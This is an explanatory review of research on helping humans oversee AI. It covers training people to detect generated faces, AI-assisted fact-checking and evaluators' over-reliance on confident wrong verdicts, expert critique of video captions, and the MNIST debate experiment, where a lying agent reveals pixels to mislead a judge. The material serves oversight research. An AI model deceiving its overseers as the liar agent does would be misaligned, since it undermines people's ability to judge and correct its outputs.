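Another option is to train evaluators to find flaws without an assistant. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 500 generated faces and 500 photographs and sorted the visible flaws into four groups: the face, the overall style, the background, and accessories and clothing. They used this list to train 524 people recruited online. Some received general training, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions covering five generators. Others received a shorter video and five practice questions about the one generator whose faces they would judge. After each practice question, participants saw an explanation of the right answer.

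Everyone took a test before and after training. The table shows accuracy when people judged one face at a time.

| Generator | General training: before | After | Specific training: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% | 67.6% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% | 77.3% | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
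| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 93.9% |

Most of these gains are larger than the three to five points that people gained from the real detectors' verdicts in Boyd and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments used StyleGAN faces and photographs from the same collection, but their results aren't directly comparable. Guo and colleagues' pictures had about nine times as many pixels, so their participants could zoom in on details that the smaller pictures may not have preserved. Many StyleGAN3 faces have small oval or diamond-shaped patterns in the skin that are clear only under magnification.

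Everyone in the experiment received some training, so part of the improvement could come from practice with the test. The difference between the two kinds of training is more reliable because the researchers assigned them at random, and it was clearest for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. General training made people worse at judging Stable Diffusion faces because they called more real photographs fake, and it also led to more of these mistakes for two other generators. The speech lesson that Bhalli and colleagues tested may also have mainly made students more suspicious.

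Someone who comes across a suspicious profile picture won't know which generator made it, so they can't choose the right training. A company's own evaluators usually know which model's output they are judging, so training specific to that model seems realistic, as long as the company updates it whenever the model changes.

Five months later, 342 participants retook the second test without further training. Accuracy had not fallen significantly for any generator or type of training. The test reused the same images, but results on a set of new images were similar. This is encouraging, though with about 34 people in each group, a moderate decline could easily have gone undetected.

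Earlier attempts to help people by telling them about flaws did worse. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* tested advice on which imperfections to look for, and Guo and colleagues report that the gains were negligible. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), some viewers received a warning about signs of fake videos, such as irregular shadows and speech glitches. The warning had no significant effect on accuracy, but those who received it seemed more confident. The newer training may have worked because it included practice with explained answers, but no experiment has compared the two methods on the same faces.

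Training people to look for local flaws may also become less useful as generators improve. In AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Amy Dawel of the Australian National University says that such training has had limited success, partly because fraudsters can avoid pictures with obvious flaws. Her team reports success training people to notice qualities of the face as a whole. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that more than half of the faces they examined from each of the newest generators they tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5, looked too perfect. Five months after training, 74% of participants said they still used this clue. An assistant would have to describe such a quality in words, because it can't put a box around something spread over the entire picture.

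## Text: fact-checking with an AI assistant

In the experiments on helping people judge faces, videos and voices, participants decided only whether these were genuine. Developers who train a model on people's judgements often need other kinds of judgement, such as whether the model's answers are true. The closest controlled evidence on helping evaluators judge truth comes from text. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had crowd workers check sentences that Google's chatbot Gemini had written for its users. The paper doesn't report training a model on the results.

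### The sentences, the AI rater and the evaluators

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", from an answer about why some lakes are green. To check it, an evaluator has to read back to see that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen, then find out whether algae feed on them. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label served as the ground truth.

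The model judge, which the researchers call an AI rater, was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks that people had written out step by step. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one, picked out useful quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and threw out badly formatted runs, which left about 33. The majority verdict became the AI rater's answer, and the share of runs with that verdict became its confidence. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the AI rater's answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

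The researchers recruited evaluators through the site Prolific and screened them for general competence, but not for skill at fact-checking. In the first wave, 475 people worked without the AI rater's help, though they could search the web. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among the people who judged each sentence was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%). The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time.

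### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues first combined the two without showing people anything from the AI rater. If $c$ is the AI rater's confidence and $T$ a threshold, the final verdict is

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{the AI rater's answer} & \text{if } c > T \\ \text{the people's majority vote} & \text{if } c \le T \end{cases}$$

Setting $T$ at 0.62 sent 280 sentences to people, about one in seven. On those sentences, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3%, 1.6 points better than the AI rater alone. The gain is small because people were 11 points better on only 15% of the sentences. It is still complementarity, achieved without anyone having to weigh the AI rater's advice against their own opinion. The rule also takes less human labor than the hybrid confirmation tree, which needs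 a person on every case.

The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences. But a range of other thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI rater, which is reassuring.

I think the more serious weakness is confident mistakes.

The AI rater got about 236 sentences wrong. Its confidence was above the threshold on about 125 of these, so no person checked them. Even if the evaluators had made no mistakes, accuracy on the whole set would have reached only about 93.5%.

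### What to show people on the remaining sentences

The researchers then tested whether the AI rater could also help people with the doubtful sentences, on which it was less accurate than people were. They tested ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's output.

Jain and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when help made people less accurate than unaided people on the sentences that the AI rater got wrong. They used this definition because an evaluator who sees only quotations has no verdict to accept. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences. Figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the paper's other results.

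| What evaluators saw | All 280 | AI rater right | AI rater wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with explanation and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| The same, with explanation, verdicts and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |

Quotations gave an uplift of six points, with no sign of over-reliance. Adding the explanation and verdicts helped people more when the AI rater was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong. Across all 280 sentences, someone who saw everything except the confidence score would gain about 25 correct answers where the rater was right and lose about 18 where it was wrong. Also showing the confidence score made little difference, even though the score was low for all these sentences and fairly well calibrated.

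The evidence for the six-point uplift is moderate. The uplift was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but with nine forms of help each compared against no help, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in five. Quotations weren't significantly better than most of the other forms. The evidence that explanations with verdicts mislead people is much stronger (p < 0.001).

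Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference, so selecting quotations seems to matter. Evaluators who read two write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, had the lowest average accuracy, 64.9%, though this wasn't significantly below unaided accuracy. They had twice as much to read as any other group, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

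Quotations may have done no harm because the AI rater can find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. But Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by the quality of the quotations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the quotations are misleading.

The researchers offered some evaluators double pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Unaided evaluators with the offer did better on the sentences that the AI rater got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it), but evaluators who saw explanations and verdicts still over-relied on them.

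### When a verdict is worth showing

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which 80 crowd workers checked claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. The workers were right 59% of the time without help, 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict, and 73% with ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Checking a claim took one minute with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read the paragraphs and 49% for those with no help.

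The two kinds of help tied in that experiment, whereas quotations came out ahead in the later one, probably because ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims and the AI rater on only 60.5% of the doubtful sentences. Suppose that a verdict with an explanation makes people $g$ points more accurate than evidence alone when the model is right, and $l$ points less accurate when it is wrong. If the model is right with probability $q$, evidence alone is better whenever

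$$q < \frac{l}{g + l}$$

In Jain and colleagues' results, $g$ is about 7 and $l$ is about 19, so the limit is 74%. In Si and colleagues' results, it is 70%. Above these limits, a developer would do better to show the verdict. But once the model is right more than about 76% of the time in the first case, or 73% in the second, its verdicts alone are more accurate than the judgments of people who read them. Showing people a verdict is therefore the most accurate option only within a narrow range. The calculation assumes that people respond in the same way however often the model is right, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but it may explain why verdicts so rarely produce complementarity.

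Explanations may be less dangerous if people can easily check them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a model's verdict and confidence on eight claims, with two evidence documents one click away. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Everyone then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. People accepted 35.5% of the wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, 39.5% when they saw an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% when they saw an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences were not significant.

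Everyone in that experiment saw a verdict, so the results can't show how much harm the verdict itself did. Explanations also made people check less. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Checking has weaknesses too. Warren and colleagues had removed the source names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

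### Practised evaluators

Jain and colleagues repeated the test of quotations with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. With the AI rater judging the rest, accuracy on the whole set was 91.3%, which is the paper's best result and two points higher than with unaided people.

Practice may explain much of those two points. The unaided votes came from the first wave, whereas the repeat was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a later wave, drawn from the same pool of people, who were by then more practised, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, close to the 75.1% that individuals had achieved with quotations in the repeat. Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full display, with explanation, verdicts and confidence, reduced it to 70.0%.

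Sending doubtful sentences to people still improved accuracy in the later wave, from 87.7% for the AI rater alone to 90.3% with unaided majority votes and 90.5% with quotations. These are probably the more relevant figures for a company whose evaluators check facts every day, and they give little reason to pay for the assistant. Every form of help also made people slower.

### Knowing that the model is usually right

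An evaluator who knows that a model is usually right may check its answers less well. *Confirmation bias* describes two studies in which participants knew that a model was usually but not always right. Each question had two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants would already know the answers. When asked directly, the models answered 75% of the questions correctly.

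In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better to accept the model's answer every time. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but when the model was wrong, they were right more often than the other half. That comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating.

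Some participants caught the model's errors by questioning it. In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. Neither would be possible with a model that is consistently wrong.

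The second study gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. They stated how likely each answer was before seeing GPT-4's answer and reasoning, after seeing them, and after the research. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could look into. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, not a significant difference.

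After the research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This could happen, for example, on a question about which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differ in a single word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Someone who looks up the shared opening and confirms that it means "at the funeral" has verified part of GPT-4's reasoning but learned nothing about which sentence is right.

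Bayes' rule makes the mistake explicit:

$$\text{odds after checking} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{model right})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{model wrong})}$$

A participant who expects GPT-4 to be right 75% of the time starts at odds of 3 to 1. The opening means the same thing whichever answer is right, so the fraction is 1 and the odds should stay at 3 to 1. A participant who treats the finding as twice as likely if GPT-4 is right moves to 6 to 1, or 86%, without having looked up the word that matters. Someone who already expects the model to be right has little reason to notice this mistake and may stop checking.

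Neither study included people who believed the model was unreliable, so they don't measure how much people's beliefs about its reliability contributed. Web pages may also mislead everyone on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who saw one. Their scores varied much more, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. The scores of people who saw GPT-4's answers clustered around 74%, as you would expect if most of them usually accepted those answers. Ten people are too few to show that evaluators would do better without help, but the result is a good reason to include an unaided group in every such test.

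The same paper suggests that the people who chatted with a model in Bowman and colleagues' experiment may instead have succeeded by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were right less often. This evidence isn't conclusive, because harder questions could also have led to longer conversations. If the explanation is right, the advantage would shrink as models become able to answer everything that their evaluators can.

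### From quotations to pictures and sounds

Sending doubtful cases to people could work for media too. A moderation team could have people judge the clips that Groh and colleagues' deepfake detector rated about equally likely to be real or fake. However, the detector rated the fake video of Kim Jong-un as very likely real, so this rule would have accepted it without human review. Running a vision-language model many times wouldn't necessarily help, because a model that can't detect a sixth finger may label the hand normal in all 50 runs.

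When the question is about a fact, a reference photograph can serve much the same purpose as a quotation. If a caption names a building, an assistant can show a photograph of that building, and the evaluator can compare it with the image being evaluated without relying on the assistant's opinion. The photograph could still show the wrong building, much as a quotation can come from a poor source.

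An assistant has no outside source to quote for a perceptual claim, such as a claim that a shadow falls the wrong way or that a speaker breathes in odd places. It can enlarge the shadow or replay two seconds of the recording, but the evaluator must then look or listen again and decide. The assistant's choice of evidence also reveals more of its verdict than it does with text. A quotation may support or contradict a claim, whereas a box around a hand suggests that something is wrong with the hand. An assistant could make its selections more neutral by including regions it considers normal.

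Neutral questions like Verus-Insight's might also avoid the hint. GPT-4's research questions, a similar kind of help, didn't improve accuracy, but that test wasn't decisive because participants had already seen GPT-4's answer, and experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. With audio, even a well-chosen question may not be enough, since an evaluator who didn't hear a flaw the first time may not hear it the second time either.

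## Video descriptions: experts correct what a model has drafted

Checking a video description requires watching the clip and knowing what to look for. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts the description and a trained expert writes down what is wrong with it. This method is called CHAI, short for Critique-based Human-AI Oversight. It reverses the roles in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, where a model's critiques helped the human evaluator.

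The descriptions, or captions, are unusually detailed, at about 400 words for a six-second clip. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, use the captions to train models that describe videos and models that generate them. A video generator can't learn the difference between a zoom and a camera movement from captions that confuse the two.

### Why untrained people describe video badly

The researchers asked crowdworkers to describe the subject, background, motion and camera of each clip in detail. The crowdworkers wrote about 110 words per clip and often lacked the right terms. They called a shot of a whole person a close-up and described an ordinary building as a circular tower because a fisheye lens had bent its edges.

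They also confused zooming with moving the camera. Both make the subject grow on the screen, but they change the rest of the picture differently. An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ from the camera appears in the image with height

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the focal length of the lens. Zooming in increases $f$, so everything grows by the same factor. Moving forward reduces $Z$, which matters more for near objects than for distant ones. Suppose a woman stands two metres from the camera and a house stands 20 metres from it. Doubling the focal length makes both look twice as large. Moving the camera one metre forward also makes the woman look twice as large, but the house only about 5% larger. Someone who knows this will compare the woman with the house, while someone who watches only the woman can't tell a zoom from a movement.

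Film-makers sometimes combine the two in a dolly zoom, which crowdworkers described as a weird warping effect. If the camera in the example backs away to four metres from the woman while the focal length doubles, she stays the same size in the frame and the house behind her grows by about 80%.

Captions can also confuse left and right. When a man faces the camera, his left hand is on the right side of the picture. If a caption says only that he moves "left", it could mean his left or the left of the frame, which are opposite directions. Cen and colleagues found such mistakes in captions written by people and by models.

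The crowdworkers had no guidelines, so we can't tell from their captions how well they would have done with them. *Towards Understanding Camera Motions in Any Video* (2025) reports a human study in which tutorials significantly improved accuracy and novices could learn to tell a zoom from a forward movement. This is still hard for models. In example clips from *When Left Is Right?* (2026), most models mistook a camera moving backwards for a zoom in, although these were selected examples that the researchers' own model got right.

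### A vocabulary from film-making

Film crews already have exact terms for these things, because a director who asks for the wrong movement gets the wrong shot. Cen and colleagues spent a year turning such terms into a common vocabulary with over 100 film-makers, game designers and other video professionals in the US and China. They first asked the professionals to describe a wide range of videos, then grouped what they mentioned into five aspects:

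- Subject covers who or what appears and what they look like.
- Scene covers the setting, the time of day, the point of view and overlays such as subtitles.
- Motion covers what the subjects do, in order.
- Spatial framing covers how much of a subject the shot shows, where it is in the frame and how far back it is.
- Camera covers height, angle, lens, focus, movement and playback speed.

These aspects are based on more than 200 "primitives", each with a definition, example videos and rules for difficult cases. For instance, a high shot counts as a bird's-eye view only if the camera points straight down. Annotators label properties such as shot size at the start and end of a shot, because a medium shot can become a close-up. The guidelines exclude opinions, because a scene that one viewer finds "inspiring" may bore another.

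A narrower question leaves less room for personal interpretation, as when annotators marked each word on a generated sign. But Cen and colleagues don't report how much their annotators agreed, so the vocabulary's effect on agreement is unknown.

### One clip, from labels to finished caption

CHAI produces a separate caption for each of the five aspects, in five steps. The researchers published an example scene caption for a clip of an aircraft flying over hills, beginning with the model's draft.

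1. Experts label the clip's primitives. For a scene caption, the relevant labels are the point of view and any overlays.
2. A program turns the labels into instructions, and a vision-language model writes a draft. In the draft for this clip, the aircraft has multiple wings and a bulbous silver nose. It flies from left to right over a barren landscape and seems to produce a large white cloud.
3. An expert watches the clip and writes a critique that gives each mistake and its correction. The aircraft has two wings and flies from right to left. The silver object is not its nose but something it drags behind its tail. The cloud was already there, and only the tops of the hills are visible, so "barren landscape" should go.
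4. A language model rewrites the draft to follow the critique. The aircraft now has two wings and tows a silver cone from right to left, away from the cloud and over the tops of brown hills.
5. The expert checks the new version against the clip. If the model ignored part of the critique, the expert corrects the caption. If the critique missed a mistake, the expert has to go back and redo the critique.

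Two of the mistakes in the draft may have the same cause, since anyone who thinks a plane is flying in the opposite direction is likely to mistake its tail for its nose.

Experts finish the subject and scene captions first. The model's instructions for drafting the motion and spatial captions then include the finished versions. If the model left a skater out of its draft of the subject caption, the expert will have added the skater before the model describes how people move.

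In CHAI, experts label each clip before a model drafts a description, so the draft can't influence their labels for details such as whether the camera moved. Someone who reads a fluent draft first may accept its account of the clip, as many evaluators did with explanations in the fact-checking experiments. The researchers don't emphasise this benefit of labelling first. It applies only to details that the primitives cover and doesn't extend to others, such as the number of wings on a plane.

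The quality of a draft seems to depend largely on the labels the model is given. The camera labels cover nearly everything in a camera caption, and the instructions tell the model to use them and not to guess. Camera drafts scored 4.4 out of 5 on average, the highest of any aspect, although models without labels tend to describe camera work badly. Spatial drafts scored 3.3, the lowest. Their labels include the shot size and the camera's height, but the model has to work out who is on the left and what is in the background.

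### Choosing, checking and paying the experts

Over 600 people applied to be annotators. They took up to six rounds of multiple-choice exams on the primitives, covering over 150 videos. About 20 of them, or roughly 3%, became caption writers, and the best eight or so became reviewers. The paper's counts of those who passed each stage vary a little. Most had professional experience with video, but a few highly motivated amateurs reached the same standard after more than three months of training.

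New caption writers first critique 100 model-written captions and compare their critiques with expert ones that the researchers wrote and reviewed. A reviewer then checks all of their real work and corrects any errors. A caption writer who disagrees with a correction can appeal to the researchers, who also spot-check the reviewers.

Pay depends on these checks. A caption writer earns $30 for ten videos, plus a $5 bonus if at least 90% of the work is correct on every task, and loses up to $15 if accuracy is low. A reviewer earns $15 if the work is that good and up to $35 if it is very poor. At every level of accuracy, the two payments add up to $50, so whatever the writer loses goes to the reviewer. This gives reviewers a reason to check carefully, but also to report mistakes that aren't there. Penalties for wrong corrections, appeals and spot checks are meant to prevent that, although the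 paper doesn't report how often reviewers were wrong.

Training is the largest cost. A new annotator typically needs one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy, which is the main reason the first release has only about 4,000 videos. In *Scalable Oversight Across Generative Visual AI*, a thesis that includes CHAI, Lin (2026) argues that oversight is getting harder because models now match or surpass most people at the skills being judged. CHAI addresses this by finding and training the few people who still see more accurately than the models, but it can't catch mistakes that even they can't see.

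### Are the captions more accurate?

Cen and colleagues had their best annotators rate captions from 1 to 5, where 5 means nothing needs changing and 3 means the caption is mostly correct but has notable errors or gaps.

| Captions | Words | Overall | Subject | Scene | Motion | Spatial | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 110 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Model drafts from expert labels | 395 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
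| Final captions | 405 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The rise from 3.9 to 5.0 is good evidence that experts found and fixed many mistakes. The gap between the crowdworkers' captions and the final ones is harder to interpret, because the crowdworkers had no training, guidelines, labels, drafts or reviewers. They also weren't told to describe spatial framing, where they scored lowest.

The perfect score deserves some suspicion. The raters came from the same project as the caption writers and had learned the same rules, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which captions were the project's own. Experts also revise each caption until they think nothing needs changing, which is the definition of a 5. The rating therefore mostly shows that one trained annotator agrees with another that a caption is finished.

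The samples were also small, at just over 20 captions per dataset. Even if 20 randomly chosen captions contain no mistakes, up to 14% of the captions in the full dataset could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level.

Two of the published examples seem to have problems. In a clip of four men with water balloons, the final caption puts one man on the far left and another "to his left", which is possible only if it means the first man's own left. The critique had used "left" without making clear whose, and the ambiguity that the vocabulary was supposed to remove remained in the final caption. In a clip of ice skaters, one skater's leggings have two white stripes in the draft and three in the final caption, although the critique never mentioned the stripes. The model may have corrected a mistake by luck or introduced a new one. An expert who checks only whether the model followed the critique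 could miss such a change.

### Is the method faster?

The abstract claims that CHAI improves both accuracy and efficiency. The introduction cites a user study in Appendix A as evidence that CHAI is more accurate and efficient than having people edit captions by hand. But Appendix A has only the ratings and an analysis of errors in existing datasets. It includes no timings and no comparison with people editing the same drafts by hand.

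The only timings are in another appendix. An expert using CHAI took about 15 minutes per video, about as long as crowdworkers in a pilot study took to write a caption from scratch. The experts' captions were 3.7 times as long and much more accurate, so they produced more per minute. But the two groups had different training and instructions, and the experts' 15 minutes probably don't include labelling, which they do on a separate platform.

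Experts still write about 220 words per video across their five critiques, twice the length of a crowdworker's whole caption. Cen and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that CHAI shifts human effort from writing to checking rather than removing it. They also mention a preliminary study in which annotators found the method faster and less tiring, but give no figures.

The paper therefore contains no controlled, timed comparison. Such a comparison would randomly assign the same experts to write a caption from scratch, edit a model's draft or critique it, all with the same labels and guidelines. People from outside the project would then rate the captions without knowing which method produced them. Comparing critiques with edits matters most, because changing "left" to "right" in a draft is quicker than writing a sentence that tells a model to do it. Critiques might still be worth the extra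 time if they have another use, such as training models.

### What poor critiques do to a model in training

For each caption, CHAI produces a draft, a critique and a final version. The researchers used about 15,000 of these sets to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, to write captions, critique them and judge them as a reward model. They kept another 5,000 sets for testing. These tests measure how well the model writes and judges, but not whether it helps people.

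To judge a caption $c$ of a video $v$, the model answers whether the caption accurately follows the instructions for its aspect. Its score is the probability that it gives to "Yes":

$$s(v, c) = P(\text{Yes} \mid v, c)$$

It is right about a clip if it scores the final caption higher than the draft. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training with worse critiques. Suppose the original critique is that a man is wearing black, not white. The inaccurate version is that he is wearing blue, not white. The incomplete version omits this point, and the version without a fix is only that he isn't wearing white. In other runs, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the critiques from the draft, with or without the video. The last column uses BLEU-4, which measures how many of the words and two- to four-word sequences in a model's caption also appear in the expert-approved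 one.

| Critiques used in training | Accuracy as reward model | Caption score (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts', after the second check | 89.8% | 18.2 |
| Experts', before the second check | 73.1% | 14.8 |
| Experts', with the fixes removed | 67.2% | 13.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro's, with the video | 62.0% | 12.7 |
| Experts', with a correction missing | 56.6% | 12.5 |
| Experts', with errors inserted | 47.1% | 12.1 |
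| Gemini-2.5-Pro's, without the video | 44.5% | 10.9 |

False critiques did the most damage of the three kinds of deliberate fault. Removing the fixes did the least, but still caused a drop of over 22 points. Critiques without fixes may be common, because Cen and colleagues estimate that about half of the human critiques in the data released by Saunders and colleagues point out a fault without giving the correction. One says only "The answer is incorrect." In CHAI, a critique like that would fail immediately, since the model couldn't use it to fix the caption.

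Gemini-2.5-Pro's critiques were worse for training than experts' unchecked critiques. That is a reason not to replace the experts with this model, but a newer one might do better. The researchers suggest using stronger critique models to help annotators, a return to the arrangement Saunders and colleagues tested, but they haven't tried it.

The cause of these differences is somewhat uncertain. A model trained only on final captions, with no critiques or yes-or-no examples, was right 50.9% of the time as a reward model. The full training includes yes-or-no examples that directly teach the model to prefer final captions to drafts. If the run with false critiques had kept those examples unchanged, it is hard to see how the model could have scored 47.1%. The researchers may also have used the bad critiques to rewrite the captions, which would have taught the model to prefer captions with new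 mistakes, but the paper doesn't report whether they did.

The second check also had a surprisingly large benefit, raising the reward model's accuracy by almost 17 points. According to the paper, 95% of captions were accurate after one round of critique and revision, and only 5% needed a second pass by a reviewer. Reviewers probably changed more than 5%, because spatial captions needed 1.4 rounds on average, which doesn't fit with 95% being finished after one, and annotators could be promoted to reviewer with 80 to 90% of their work correct. Even so, the paper reports no repeated runs or margins of error, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A second check by a well-paid reviewer still seems sensible, given how often skilled annotators made mistakes.

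High accuracy as a reward model also doesn't prove that the model uses the video. One model writes the drafts and another may rewrite them, so the final captions could differ from the drafts in style as well as accuracy. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B preferred the final caption only 38.4% of the time, clearly below chance. It may have made the same visual mistakes as the drafting model, or it may have favored the draft's style. Testing the trained reward model without the video would help to show how much it depends on style.

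The same problem affects the headline claim that the trained model beats larger commercial ones. Its captions scored 18.2 on BLEU-4, compared with 5.7 for GPT-5 and 5.1 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. But BLEU-4 measures how closely a caption matches the wording of the experts' captions, so a correct caption in different words would score badly. Only the trained model had seen thousands of captions in the experts' style.

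In one last test, the researchers fine-tuned Wan2.2, an open video generator, on about 150,000 professional clips captioned by their trained model. Three experts then rated how well its videos followed 200 detailed prompts. The average was 3.95 out of 5, compared with 3.64 after fine-tuning on captions from the untrained Qwen model and 3.23 with no fine-tuning. Better captions seem to have helped, but fine-tuning on the untrained model's captions already produced more than half of the improvement. The prompts also came from the project's own test captions, which favored the generator trained on captions with the same vocabulary.

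## Handwritten digits: debate with a judge who sees a few pixels

The experts who corrected video captions could see mistakes that the model had missed. If models become able to detect more than any expert can, a less capable person will have to decide which of their claims to believe. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models argue in front of that person. The paper tested a very simple version on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network, so the experiment didn't test whether debate helps people.

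### The idea of debate

In the proposal, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this is true for a given kind of question.

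A debate can also settle a question that is too big for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers, but the same procedure works for a photograph of a crowd. Suppose Alice says the photograph shows 1,000 people and Bob disagrees. Alice gives a count for each half of the picture, Bob picks the half where he thinks her count is wrong, and Alice divides that half again. After ten rounds, the disputed part is roughly a thousandth of the picture, which the judge can check at a glance. If Alice's total was wrong, at least one of her two counts must be wrong in every round, so Bob can always pick a half with a wrong count.

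In complexity theory, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle the questions in the class NP by looking at one agent's answer. If the agents debate perfectly, the same judge can settle the questions in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues treat this result as an analogy, because the proof assumes that the judge never makes mistakes and that the agents have unlimited computing power. Irving has continued to work on debate at the UK AI Security Institute. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), also from the institute, outlines how a developer might use debate in arguing that a system is safe.

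### The rules of the pixel game

The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on a black background. Both agents see the whole image. The researchers make one agent honest and the other a liar. The version with commitment works like this:

1. The honest agent claims the true digit, and the liar claims one of the other nine.
2. The agents take turns revealing one pixel each, up to a total of four or six. They can reveal only nonzero pixels, which are the ones that belong to the writing. The judge receives each pixel's real position and brightness, so neither agent can fake one.
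3. The judge gives each of the ten digits a score based on the revealed pixels alone. The agent whose digit has the higher score wins, and the other eight scores don't count.

Without commitment, the liar doesn't have to name a digit. The judge picks the digit with the highest score out of all ten, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong.

The researchers trained one judge on four random nonzero pixels per image and another on six. They kept the judges fixed during the games, because training a judge then would require knowing the right answers, and real overseers can't assume they know them. A judge that learned alongside the agents might also treat their choices as a code. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) gives an example of a debate in which the judge classifies everything correctly, although no single feature it sees is informative about the class.

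The agents were untrained search programs. Before each move, they tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge to score the results. For the version with commitment, the researchers ran three games for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any of the lies worked.

### One game, step by step

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post about the paper, illustrates a game with an image of a 5. If the liar moves first, it goes like this:

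1. Alice, the liar, claims that the image shows a 6. Bob claims that it shows a 5.
2. Alice reveals a pixel on the curve at the bottom, which could belong to either digit.
3. Bob reveals a pixel at the top right, where most 6s have no writing.
4. They each do this twice more, Alice along the bottom curve and Bob at the top right.
5. The judge gives 5 a higher score than 6, and Bob wins.

Suppose the final scores were 2.5 for an 8, 2.1 for a 5 and 1.4 for a 6 (these numbers are invented). With commitment, Bob would win, because 5 scored higher than 6. Without commitment, Alice would win, because the judge's top choice is 8, which neither had argued for.

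### How often honesty won

The debate columns show how often the honest agent won on the MNIST test images.

| Pixels | Who moved first | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Honest agent | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | Honest agent | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
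| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

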